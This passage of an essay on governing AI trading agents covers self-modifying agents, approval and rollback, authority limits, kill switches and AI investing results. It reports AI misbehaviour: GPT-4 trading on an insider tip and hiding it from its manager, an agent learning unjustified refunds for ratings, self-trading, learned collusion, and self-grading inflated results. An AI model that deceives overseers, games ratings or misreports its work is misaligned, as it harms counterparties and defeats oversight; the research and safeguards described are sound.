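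Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that all seven models they tested carried out more harmful requests after building up experience from harmless web and household tasks. On one web test, GPT-4o's rate of carrying out harmful requests rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 23%. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the memories of earlier tasks with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories was responsible.

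This is probably because records of completed tasks contain many examples of acting and few of holding back. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests. A trading agent's memory could have a similar imbalance, since it will include the result of every purchase but perhaps nothing about the purchases the agent was right to avoid. These tests didn't involve trading, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

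*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that agents may also keep a lesson in memory but lose the conditions under which they learned it. For example, an agent might save the rule "Buy chip makers after bad results" after it worked five times in a rising market, but not record that the market was rising.

Some of this drift is sudden. In a simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had dropped sharply. A quarterly review could miss a change like this for months, so it's better to run a short set of tests after every update to the agent's memory.

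When the researchers told the coding agent to treat memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate only partly recovered, from 54.4% to 66.9%. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may hold up better. But *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), published in November, still calls it an open question whether a system can stay safe while repeatedly modifying itself without human input.

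Quality is easier to measure than safety, but repeated testing inflates the measurements. In *MadEvolve* (2026), Claude proposed 200 edits to a trading strategy, of which 170 ran successfully. Simulated profit on 2024 data rose from $82,615 to $583,783. On data from January to October 2025, which the search had not used, the best version made $340,326. Its average monthly profit was about 70% of the 2024 level.

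So the edits seem to have had some real benefit, but the score used to select them overstated it. If 170 edits were all useless and each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, eight or nine would still pass on average. If an agent can keep trying edits until one passes, that edit needs a final test on data the agent has never used.

### Steward's fixed core

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a trading system that can edit only some parts of itself. Steward ran for five months in 2026 on a practice account of $100,000. Each quarter, one of its agents reviews the results and proposes up to three short additions to other agents' prompts. It submits them on a form that accepts only six agents as targets. The agents that check risk and review positions aren't among the six, and the trading limits are in code that no prompt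 can alter.

Ordinary code then rejects proposals that are near-duplicates, are too long, or contain words such as "never", "always" and "override". These checks are crude, and would reject "never buy without a stop order" but accept "be flexible about stops when confidence is high". Their crudeness does limited damage in Steward because the fixed code still refuses any purchase without a stop order.

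The system's first proposed addition to its prompt failed because it was 282 characters long and the limit was 200. Feng and colleagues then replayed 15 recorded mornings with and without the addition and found that it would have made almost no difference. In the replays, the original prompt still proposed ten of the purchases the addition was meant to discourage. With the addition, eight of those ten stayed within one percentage point of their original size.

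By the next quarter the length limit was 300 characters, and Steward added an instruction to a prompt without human review. The instruction told the agent that reviews each day to make an explicit recommendation whenever the same missed opportunity came up on three or more evenings. In replays of evenings when this applied, the agent made such a recommendation in 5 of 20 runs, compared with none under the old prompt. But it named no more of the recurring opportunities than before (25 of 64, against 26). The instruction depended on a count of past evenings that the agent didn't receive. The automatic checks couldn't detect this problem, but a replay costing about $16 revealed it. Feng and colleagues now propose replaying each edit before applying it.

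Steward also shows why an agent shouldn't grade its own changes. Its reviewing agent rated 134 of 163 sales (82%) as correct. When code compared the shares with the market over the next 20 days, only 42% of the sales the agents had chosen counted as correct. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of sales, but the gap between them is large.

### From proposal to release

Suppose the agent running the $20,000 account needs approval to add a program that searches company filings for signs of falling orders. It should first submit a written proposal with the exact code, the permissions the code needs and the expected effect. The effect should be specific enough to check against past filings, such as "sell sooner when a company reports falling orders" rather than "improve returns". The owner also needs to know what the agent can change, what triggers an update and which period of past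 data it uses, which Xia and colleagues ask researchers to report.

The program should first run in a sandbox with copies of the data, no trading credentials and no internet connection. This is especially important for outside tools, because models are poor at spotting malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7% of them. Even with an explicit instruction to check for safety, that model refused only 69%. Malicious code can also stay inactive during testing, so the restrictions should remain after release. For example, a program that searches filings should still have no trading credentials, because it never needs them.

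The new version is then tested on fixed cases that the agent can't edit, and it must handle those that the approved version already gets right. For this program, the cases might include 30 old filings, some with falling orders, some without, and a few where the right decision is to do nothing. *Self-Harness* (2026), which studied agents that edit the software around their own model, kept only edits that passed this kind of test. It warns that higher-stakes changes need a stricter standard. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) adds a check that the changed code actually ran during the test, since an edit can otherwise pass because nothing used it. EU trading firms must also show that their systems can handle twice the message or trade volume of the previous six months, according to CMS, and a few new sub-agents could use up that spare capacity.

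The reviewer then gets the proposal, the test results and every change since the last approved version. The reviewer can't be the agent that wrote the program, or a sub-agent it created. Another model can look for bugs, but a person should decide whether to approve a material change. The approval should apply to one exact version. Ordinary code can enforce this by computing a fingerprint of the approved files and blocking anything that doesn't match.

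A new version of the program should start with little money. The owner might let it manage $1,000 for a month while the old version keeps the other $19,000. If the new version trades without borrowing or selling short, it can lose at most $1,000. A month is long enough to reveal repeated orders or misread filings, but far too short to show that the new version invests better. A month's trial may also miss a fault that appears only in a falling market, so the owner should raise the amount in steps.

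Finally, the owner needs a way to restore the earlier version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes rollback among the basic safeguards for agents, alongside sandboxes and narrow permissions. In Steward, a single command undoes a whole quarter's edits. Restoring old files may not be enough. If the new version saved bad lessons to memory, the old version will read them, so the owner has to restore the memory from the same date. The owner also needs to revoke any new tokens and cancel open orders. The account will still hold whatever the new version bought, and the old version may have no instructions for those holdings, so the rollback plan should specify in advance who decides whether to sell them.

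## When should an agent's authority shrink, grow or stop?

An agent's permissions can become out of date even if its owner reviews every change to it. Suppose an owner tests a trading agent in a calm market, and on Monday lets it place orders of up to $10,000 without approval. By Tuesday, the AI company may have updated the model, the price feed may be running two minutes late, or prices may be swinging more widely than in any of the tests. The agent still has the same credentials and limits, but the tests are now a poor guide to what it will do.

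The EU's testing rules in Article 5, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), apply when a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, but not when only the market changes.

One remedy is to separate an agent's authority ceiling from its effective authority, rather than combining them in a single written limit. The ceiling is the most that the responsible person or institution has ever allowed the agent to do. Effective authority is what the agent may do now, which can be much less than the ceiling but never more.

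### Recalculating what an agent may do

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a way to recalculate an agent's effective authority whenever the conditions behind it change, using a trading agent as the worked example. Shajari is an independent researcher in Canada with patents pending on related methods.

The owner first declares a ceiling, which in the example is $30,000 per order. The system then collects evidence, such as test results, and checks whether each item is valid and applicable. An item is valid if it is genuine and still in date, and applicable if the conditions it depends on still hold. One set of test results in the example applies only to a particular version of the model, with price data no more than 30 seconds old and a market in a normal or elevated state. If the owner switches to a new model, those results remain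 valid as a record of the old one, but they no longer apply.

Evidence that passes both checks can support claims, such as that the model is reliable or that the risk controls are working. The example requires nine of these claims before the agent may trade real money without approval. Finally, the owner's policy turns the supported claims into permissions. With all nine in place, it allows orders of up to $10,000, a third of the ceiling. In symbols,

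A_eff = F(A, X, E, C, P), where A_eff never exceeds A

Here A is the ceiling, X the current state of the agent and its surroundings, E the valid and applicable evidence, C the claims this evidence supports, and P the policy.

Each time an agent's effective authority changes, the system gives it a new version number, and every approved order carries the number that was current when it was approved. Shajari gives the example of an order approved under version 41 that then waits in a queue. Suppose it is worth $8,000. Before it leaves the queue, new evidence cuts the agent's limit from $10,000 to $1,000, which creates version 42. A program that checks only whether an order was approved would send it. Shajari's gateway compares the two version numbers, refuses the order and requires a new approval under version 42, which an $8,000 order can't get. A $500 order approved under version 41 would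 also need a new approval, but it could get one.

Nobody edited a limit or policy in this example, so a system that cancels old approvals only after such an edit would have sent the order.

Some approvals cover a single trade. If a compliance officer approves one order and then withdraws the approval, the agent's general authority doesn't change, so neither does the version number. Shajari proposes a second version number for these cases, but his prototype doesn't include it.

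### Available credit is not permission

Shajari also separates what an account can pay for from what the agent may do with it. Suppose an account holds $20,000 in cash and the broker offers to lend another $20,000. The account can pay for a $25,000 order, but the gateway must refuse it if the owner has forbidden borrowing. Conversely, an agent with permission to place $10,000 orders can't buy $10,000 of shares if the account has only $4,000 left and can't borrow.

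This matters because brokers change their credit limits for their own reasons. Suppose an owner caps the agent at half of the account's "buying power", which usually includes available credit. If the broker doubles the credit line, the agent's cap rises too, although the owner didn't decide to raise it and may not know that it rose.

### What the tests covered

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading project called AI Hedge Fund and connected it to a simulated broker. In the main test, the market moved into a state that the evidence didn't cover, while the model, its tools and its credentials stayed the same. The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent lost its permission to trade real money, so it could only propose orders. When the market returned to normal, the earlier permissions came back.

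Other scenarios tested narrower points:

- The gateway refused an order that carried version 1 after authority had moved to version 2, and the simulated broker never received it.
- Changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect on authority, as intended.
- Two policies gave different results from the same evidence. The cautious one stopped live trading, while the other still allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

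These results show that the code follows its own rules in scripted cases. One author wrote the design, the software and the scenarios, and trading was the only domain he evaluated. He fed each change directly to the system, so the tests don't show whether it would detect a late price feed or a strange market. If the monitoring misses a change, version 41 stays current and the gateway keeps accepting its orders. The gateway can't recall an order that a real broker has already accepted.

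Shajari acknowledges these limits and adds that an agent may behave differently under test than in use, so even genuine, applicable evidence can make the agent look better than it is. He didn't compare the design with a well-built simpler one. For example, approvals that expire after 60 seconds would also stop many stale orders and are much easier to build.

### A simpler ladder

Many owners could manage with four levels of authority. The table adapts the trading example in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026).

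| Level | What the agent does | What its mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Retrieves prices, filings and holdings | Leave out or leak information |
| Propose | Recommends selling 20 shares at $49.50 | Persuade the owner to make a bad trade |
| Act with approval | Sends the order once the owner agrees | Lose money if the owner misses the mistake |
| Act within caps | Sends orders without asking, up to set limits | Lose money before anyone looks |

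An owner can reduce an agent's authority by moving the agent back to an earlier row of the table. One line of code could reproduce most of Shajari's main test by limiting the agent to proposals when the market is more volatile than it was in testing. His fuller design becomes worthwhile when a firm has dozens of agents and hundreds of test results, and nobody can remember which permission depends on which test.

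A ladder's weakness is that it puts several different things on one scale. "Act within caps" could mean $100 orders in three large companies or $1 million orders in options. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes a five-level scale for financial agents, calls the scale a simplification and recommends a fuller profile that includes reversibility, the sensitivity of the data and how quickly a person can step in. A practical compromise is to choose a level for each action. The same agent might sell shares within caps, need approval to buy them, and have no permission to withdraw cash.

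Level numbers can also mislead, because the same number means different things on different scales. A board told that its firm uses only "level 3 agents" would learn little about how closely people oversee them. At Shajari's level A3, an agent trades without approval within set bounds. At level A3 in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), people supervise the agent while it works. At level 3 in *SoK* (2026), a study of the security of financial agents, an agent runs a whole portfolio with no human check on individual transactions.

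Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A better model alone is therefore not a reason to give an agent more authority. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) bases that decision on an action's consequences and how easily someone can reverse it, and proposes automating only small, checkable actions within strict limits. Reversibility is hard to judge for trades, because an owner can buy back shares that an agent sold by mistake, but perhaps at a much higher price.

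### Shrinking automatically, growing by decision

There is a good case for letting ordinary code reduce an agent's authority without human approval. An unnecessary reduction usually means missing some trades, but failing to make a necessary one can lose all the money in the account. Code can also react while the owner is asleep.

Automatic reductions in authority can still do harm because they are most likely in a turbulent market, when the agent may also need to sell. An agent that may only propose trades cannot sell a falling stock if nobody is awake to approve the sale. So a reduction, like the value caps in the AllPath trading agent, should normally exempt orders that close existing positions. Shajari also warns of attackers who set off false alarms to keep an agent from working.

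If an agent's authority shrinks whenever volatility rises above 30% and returns whenever it falls below 30%, a market hovering around 30% could change the agent's permissions many times a day and cancel its pending approvals each time. The owner can prevent this by requiring volatility to stay below, say, 25% for five days before authority returns.

Proposals differ more on increases. Shajari would let code restore or expand authority below the ceiling if the owner's policy allows it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, also allow increases below a fixed ceiling when specified evidence supports them. Their rule for the authority in use is

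active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both the ceiling and the system's proposal. If the ceiling covers shares and bonds and the system proposes shares and options, the agent may trade only shares. Each permission also has a list, fixed in advance, of changes that don't suspend it. If the agent gets a new model and that change isn't on the list, the permission is suspended, even if every order the agent tries to place is small.

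*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* is stricter and requires documented human approval for every upgrade.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the owner treats restoring an earlier limit differently from setting a higher one. When a price feed fails and then works again, code can safely restore the $10,000 limit, since a person has already approved it for those conditions. Raising the limit to $20,000 for the first time is a new decision about how much to risk, and a person should make it. Otherwise, good results in a long rising market could trigger a series of automatic increases, leaving the agent with its largest limit just before prices fall.

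### What track record would justify an increase?

Profit is a poor basis for promotion because luck hides skill for so long. Suppose an agent beats its benchmark by 2 percentage points a year on average, and the gap between them typically varies by 5 points from year to year. For that lead to stand two standard errors above zero, a common test for ruling out luck, the owner needs

years = (2 × 5 / 2)² = 25

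Mistakes are easier to count. If an agent places n orders without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean orders, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that errors happen less than once in 10,000 orders, the agent needs about 30,000 clean orders, which takes 300 trading days at 100 orders a day. The error count should include bad orders that the gateway refused, because they show what the agent would have done without it.

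Even this calculation assumes that the agent and the market stay much the same. If the AI company replaces the model every three months, an agent placing 100 orders a day never reaches 30,000 on one version. The owner then has to decide how much of the old record still applies, or rely more on tests that the new version can take in a day.

The source of an agent's track record matters as well as its length. Zhang and Zhang note that the session requesting more authority often also produces the test results and task histories that support the request. They would use such results to decide how much of the existing ceiling the agent can use, but a stronger security guarantee needs something the agent can't produce itself, such as an outside evaluation or a new human signature. Shajari adds that practice trading is a poor guide to live problems such as partly filled orders or the agent's own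 effect on prices. He would expand one permission at a time, so a good record with small orders in heavily traded shares wouldn't qualify the agent to borrow.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* lists further conditions for an upgrade, including evidence from stress tests, a way to reverse it and a time limit. The time limit is especially useful. If a higher cap expires after three months, an owner who forgets to review it ends up with the old, lower cap.

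### The case for a low fixed cap

An owner could avoid most of these mechanisms by setting a low, fixed cap. To check a $1,000 cap on orders, the owner sends a test order for $1,001 and confirms that the gateway refuses it. Checking a cap that moves between $1,000 and $10,000 also requires checking the market monitor, the evidence records, the conditions attached to each test and the policy that combines them. An error in any of these could leave the cap at $10,000 when it should be lower.

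A moving cap reduces the agent's usual exposure, but it doesn't lower the maximum loss that an owner should plan for. If the monitoring fails or someone manipulates the evidence, the agent may be able to use everything up to the cap's ceiling. The ceiling therefore has to be an amount the owner can afford to lose.

A cap low enough for the worst conditions also prevents larger trades on ordinary days. An agent that manages $5 million and can place twenty $1,000 orders a day can move only 0.4% of the portfolio daily. Its owner will soon be approving exceptions or raising the cap. Zhang and Zhang describe the same trade-off, in which a high ceiling weakens the guarantee and a low one interrupts useful work, but they haven't measured how often either happens.

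For a $20,000 account, the low fixed cap is the better choice, perhaps with one or two simple alarms that stop purchases. A large institution has more to gain from authority that varies and can pay people to test the monitoring, but it still needs a fixed ceiling above the varying limit.

### Cancelling orders and closing positions

Removing all of an agent's authority requires a kill function that immediately cancels open orders and blocks new ones. Article 12 of the EU rules, also in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a trading firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one agent without stopping the rest.

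ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a mix of switches and procedures across different systems instead of a single switch, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset. If a firm's own systems can't delete its orders, it can ask the exchange to do so. Article 18 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function for that situation, for erroneous duplicate orders and for suspensions.

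Article 12 covers orders that haven't yet traded, not positions the firm already holds. By the time Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken basket in 2022, the firm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. Cancelling orders stops a position from growing, but someone still has to decide whether to keep it, sell it or hedge it. Selling everything at once may push the price down and turn a small loss into a large one.

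Stopping halfway through a hedge can leave an account in more danger than before. Suppose an agent plans to buy $1 million of one oil company's shares and sell short $1 million of another's, to profit if the first company's shares do better. The kill function stops the agent after it has bought all of the first but sold only $400,000 of the second. If both shares then fall by 10%, the finished trade would have roughly broken even, while the unfinished one loses $100,000 − $40,000 = $60,000.

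Cancelling every order can also remove protection. A stop order to sell a falling share is an unexecuted order, so a kill function that cancels everything removes it too. This is a good reason to use the power to cancel only some orders. A firm could first block new purchases, then cancel the orders that add risk, and keep the protective ones until a person has looked at the account. If the protective orders might also be faulty, for example after a pricing error, the firm should cancel them too and have another system or a trader take over the positions.

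As with a rollback, the owner has to plan for those positions in advance. The agent shouldn't be the only one able to carry out the plan, since an owner who stops an agent because its judgment has failed can't sensibly ask it to unwind the portfolio.

### When many agents stop at once

A stop that is safe for one firm can hurt the market if many firms stop their agents at the same time. Suppose there are orders to buy 100,000 shares of a company within 1% of the last price, and trading agents placed the orders for 70,000 of those shares. A pension fund that sells 50,000 shares will move the price by less than 1%. If the agents all cancel first, orders for only 30,000 shares remain in that range, and the fund has to sell its last 20,000 shares more than 1% below the last price. That fall may trigger loss limits at other firms. If their agents respond by selling what they own, the price falls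 further.

Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England warns in *Agents of change* that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in November that trading agents could also threaten liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers. But Breeden says that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents lead to herding.

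Firms can reduce the danger by stopping agents in stages when there is time, and ESMA's guidance already mentions gradual procedures to limit disorder. An agent whose only problem is an unfamiliar market could place smaller orders for a few minutes before it withdraws, but one that is sending thousands of mistaken orders has to stop at once, whatever the effect on liquidity. Firms could also avoid setting every agent's loss limit at the same round number, such as a 5% fall.

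Breeden says that simulation work could explore market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a halt would give people time to find the fault and would keep agents from selling into a market with few buyers. But it would leave healthy firms with half-finished hedges, and some might rush to sell in related markets that were still open.

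## What can go wrong while every limit is respected?

Suppose the agent with the $20,000 account puts $2,000 into each of ten chip makers that have been in the news all month. The orders are small, the prices are close to the last trade and no holding exceeds 10% of the account, so the gateway passes everything. If chip shares then fall by 30%, the owner loses $6,000, or somewhat less if a drawdown limit stops the agent during the fall. A cap on holdings in each industry would have prevented this mistake. But numerical limits don't assess whether an agent has good reasons for its trades. They also miss most kinds of misconduct, and they don't detect that thousands of other agents are buying the same shares.

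### How well do AI agents invest?

Public contests between AI traders have mostly gone badly. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models each received $10,000 to trade US technology shares for two weeks. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reported in May 2026 that over four such contests the models lost about a third of the money and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Some models traded far too often. Under one prompt, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20, which did best, made 158. The article also cites 11 contests counted by the blog Flat Circle. At least one model made money in each, but the median model did so in only two.

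Two weeks is too short to judge an investor, and one of the Alpha Arena contests encouraged high leverage. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) describes a calmer test. It collected daily stock recommendations in real time, and so without hindsight, from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The portfolios favoured large companies whose prices had been rising, and the models chose them mainly by how much media attention they received. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026), one version of ChatGPT kept 18% to 20% of its portfolio in Nvidia throughout, and the chosen companies appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. The portfolios beat the S&P 500, but their lead was unremarkable after accounting for either trading costs or the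 industries they were in.

In a more recent test, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) gave six models a replay of the US market from 2 January to 11 November 2026. The models could buy shares in up to ten of 56 large companies and changed their holdings once a week. Their average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1% after costs. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 12.1%, and a simple rule that follows price trends returned 19.0%.

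Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile among these swaps, while an agent with no skill would rank at the 50th on average. The active models preferred companies with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the next week's returns (a correlation of 0.004). In a separate experiment, two of the models earned about as much without headlines as with them.

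In a replay of the 2020 crash, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Selling near the bottom is an expensive mistake, but it would never trigger a cap on exposure, because it reduces exposure.

The six models were small or mid-size, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results don't measure what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. There is some evidence that a stronger model wouldn't help much. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* compared leading models on 416 recorded trading decisions and found no reliable difference in quality. Its real-money fleet traded volatile crypto tokens for three weeks in February and March 2026. Only 16% of about 3,500 accounts made a profit, though a 2.3% fee on every trade made profits hard to earn. In its later fleet, which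 traded mostly with simulated money, 15% of agents were ahead over a week in August, compared with 53% of retail traders on the same exchange.

Some AI trading results are better. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that AI agents often beat a buy-and-hold strategy in live trading, although one agent's result on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22% depending on which model it used. *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain* (Sikder, 2026) reports that a portfolio run with Claude gained 19.04% between March and 4 August 2026, while the S&P 500 gained 12.24%.

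That lead of 6.8 points is weak evidence of skill. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. Successful portfolios also get more publicity than unsuccessful ones. If a company launches seven portfolios and each has an even chance of beating the index by luck, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.5⁷) that at least one will.

Zhu and Cai reviewed the public evidence up to August 2026 and found no general AI method that had delivered lasting returns above the market after costs. They add that private firms may have better systems than the ones they publish. Hedge funds are one place to look for such systems. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that hedge funds using AI beat other hedge funds in the early years, but their lead shrank over time, even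 for the first funds to adopt AI.

### Why backtests flatter language models

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices, which is far quicker than waiting a year for live results. But a language model's training data may cover the test period. If an agent sells its technology shares in a replay of January 2022, it may be forecasting or drawing on thousands of articles about the fall that followed.

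Wang measured how much GPT-5.6 Luna remembered by asking it, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, its guesses were much more weakly related to the actual moves, and that relation may have been due to chance.

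Hiding company names and dates is only a partial remedy. Zhu and Cai cite evidence that models can still recognise the period from other details. They describe a better approach: train a series of models, each only on text up to a certain date, and test each on later periods. In selected tests, these models came close to the apparent performance of contaminated ones, so some of the value in financial text seems to be real.

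Imprecise timestamps can also leak future news into a backtest. Suppose a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes. A database that records only the date will match the news to that day's closing price, so the backtest will buy at 4:00 p.m., before the announcement. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad. The rule earned 0.32% per trade on 2026 data when news was matched by date, but lost 0.07% when news was matched by the minute and trades were made at the next opening price.

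Researchers don't always guard against such leaks. Xia and colleagues examined 80 trading systems and found reports of a chronological split between training and test data for 50 of them.

### Testing an agent before giving it money

An owner can at least require an agent to beat cheap alternatives before funding it. *CLQT* (2026), a proposed benchmark for portfolio agents, compares each agent after costs with eight such alternatives, including an index fund, a mix of 60% shares and 40% government bonds, and equal amounts of every share the agent may buy. The comparison also has to account for the agent's risk. All six of Wang's models lost less than the S&P 500 in a replay of 2022, but on average they had less than half their money in shares. An owner could have got much the same protection by keeping half the account in cash.

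Such tests are better at exposing false claims than at finding skill. Wang planted 48 leaks of future information in the benchmark, and an automatic check caught all of them when it tested the days on which the agents made decisions. When it tested fixed days instead, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data. Even without leaks, a year of returns is so noisy that an agent would need to beat its benchmark by about 14 percentage points, after adjusting for risk, to rule out luck. An agent that passes may still lose money when it trades with real money.

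The agents were much better at following a strategy than at inventing one. When Wang told a GPT-5.6 Luna agent to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and fell in all six comparisons. This favours using an agent to carry out a strategy that the owner or an investment committee has already chosen.

### Misconduct within the limits

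In 2023, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio under pressure to improve its results. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and had been told that the company's management disapproved of insider trading. It often bought the shares anyway, and then usually hid the tip when it explained the trade to its manager. Such a purchase can be small, fairly priced and in a permitted share, and so pass every numerical check. The experiment shows that this behaviour is possible, but GPT-4 is long out of date, so the result doesn't show how common the behaviour is now.

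In the 2026 simulation by Nandi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes traded with itself until a gate blocked such orders. People sometimes do this deliberately to make a market look busier than it is, which is illegal in many markets. The gate blocks these orders whether or not they are meant to mislead anyone.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied a form of misconduct that is much harder to block. They simulated a market in which several trading programs had some information about an asset's true value and used reinforcement learning, or trial and error, to learn from their own profits. The programs came to earn more than competition would allow, without any agreement or communication between them.

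A simplified example shows how traders can earn more by each buying less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $112, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $108 and each makes 400 × $4 = $1,600 (assuming they pay the final price for every share). If each buys only 300, the price stops at $106 and each makes 300 × $6 = $1,800. The people who sell to them then get $2 less per share, and the market price stays further from the true value.

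Either trader can earn more in a single round by cheating. If it buys 400 shares while the other buys 300, the price moves to $107 and it earns 400 × $5 = $2,000. The programs can't see one another's orders, but they can detect a higher price than usual. In one of the two mechanisms that Dou and colleagues found, they learn to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which cuts each trader's profit to $1,600 per round in this example. A trader that cheats therefore earns an extra $200 once, then $200 less than usual in every round of punishment.

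*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this mechanism works only when prices are not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage is not too large. Random trading by others also has to be light enough for a program to detect cheating from the price.

The second mechanism needs no punishment and can persist even in efficient markets. A program tries a large order, unrelated trades move the price against it, and it learns to avoid large orders. If it had been lucky instead, it would have kept placing large orders and learned that they were less profitable than they first seemed. Bad luck therefore affects a program's behavior for longer than good luck does, and programs that learn in the same way all become too cautious.

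These results may not carry over to every kind of AI. The programs were not language models, and *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) found that whether learning algorithms keep prices high depends heavily on the algorithm. Some learned to charge nearly competitive prices. One learned to charge the maximum when demand was predictable, but generally charged much less when demand was noisy. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) studied two programs that each had a block of shares to trade. Their trading costs were lower than expected under competition, but the paper does not go as far as calling this collusion.

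### Intent and surveillance

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and that wrongdoing requires intent. This is a reasonable complaint about the word "collusion", but it also describes a gap in the law. Competition law generally looks for an agreement, which these programs don't make, yet the sellers in the example lose $2 a share whether or not anyone planned it.

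Laws on manipulation have a similar problem. In US futures markets, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Suppose an agent offers to buy 5,000 shares, waits for the price to rise, sells 500 shares it already owns and then cancels the large order. A person who did this repeatedly to mislead others would be spoofing, while a market maker might cancel the same order because the market had moved. If an agent did it, a prosecutor would still have to prove intent. The developer may have asked only for profit, and the agent's written explanation is poor evidence, because research cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) finds that trading agents' stated reasoning does not reliably reflect how they reach their decisions. EU law depends less on intent, since it also covers orders that are likely to give a misleading signal.

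Market surveillance software can flag an agent that repeatedly places large orders on one side of the market, trades on the other and then cancels the large orders. This does not require knowing the agent's motive. The broker can then stop the agent while people investigate. The alerts help only if somebody acts on them, which did not happen at Citigroup in 2022.

Collusion of the kind Dou and colleagues describe would be much harder to spot, because the programs look like cautious traders. The study used simulated markets, so its results don't show whether regulators could detect such collusion in real trading records. A firm could test its own program in a simulated market against a deliberately aggressive rival. If the program punishes the rival at a cost to itself, it has probably learned the form of collusion that relies on punishment. The test would miss the form that doesn't.

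### Do agents trade alike?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) tested the fear that AI traders will follow the crowd, as people often do, and found that AI models relied on their own signals more often than finance professionals had. Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 professionals. Each trader received a private signal, correct 70% of the time, about whether an asset was worth 0 or 100, and could also see earlier trades. In the two versions of the experiment, the professionals acted on their own signal in 46% and 51% of decisions. Four AI models did so in 61% and 97% on average, and never followed the crowd against their own signal.

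The agents were less prone to herding partly because they ignored useful information. In one case, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 calculated that the asset was worth 70 given a good signal and 30 given a bad one, so it would buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. It had ignored the earlier trades, which would have raised those values to 96 and 83, making buying the better choice after either signal.

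When Hansen and Lee explained to the agents how to maximise profit, the agents followed the crowd in 47% of decisions and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A trading firm has good reason to give its agents similar guidance. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more in a crisis, when herding would matter most.

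Agents can also make the same trade without copying one another, because they read the same things or reason in the same way. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), many models agreed with analysts' ratings more than 90% of the time once they could see them. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained, and found that what remained was correlated across models. For N agents, the variance of the average leftover is

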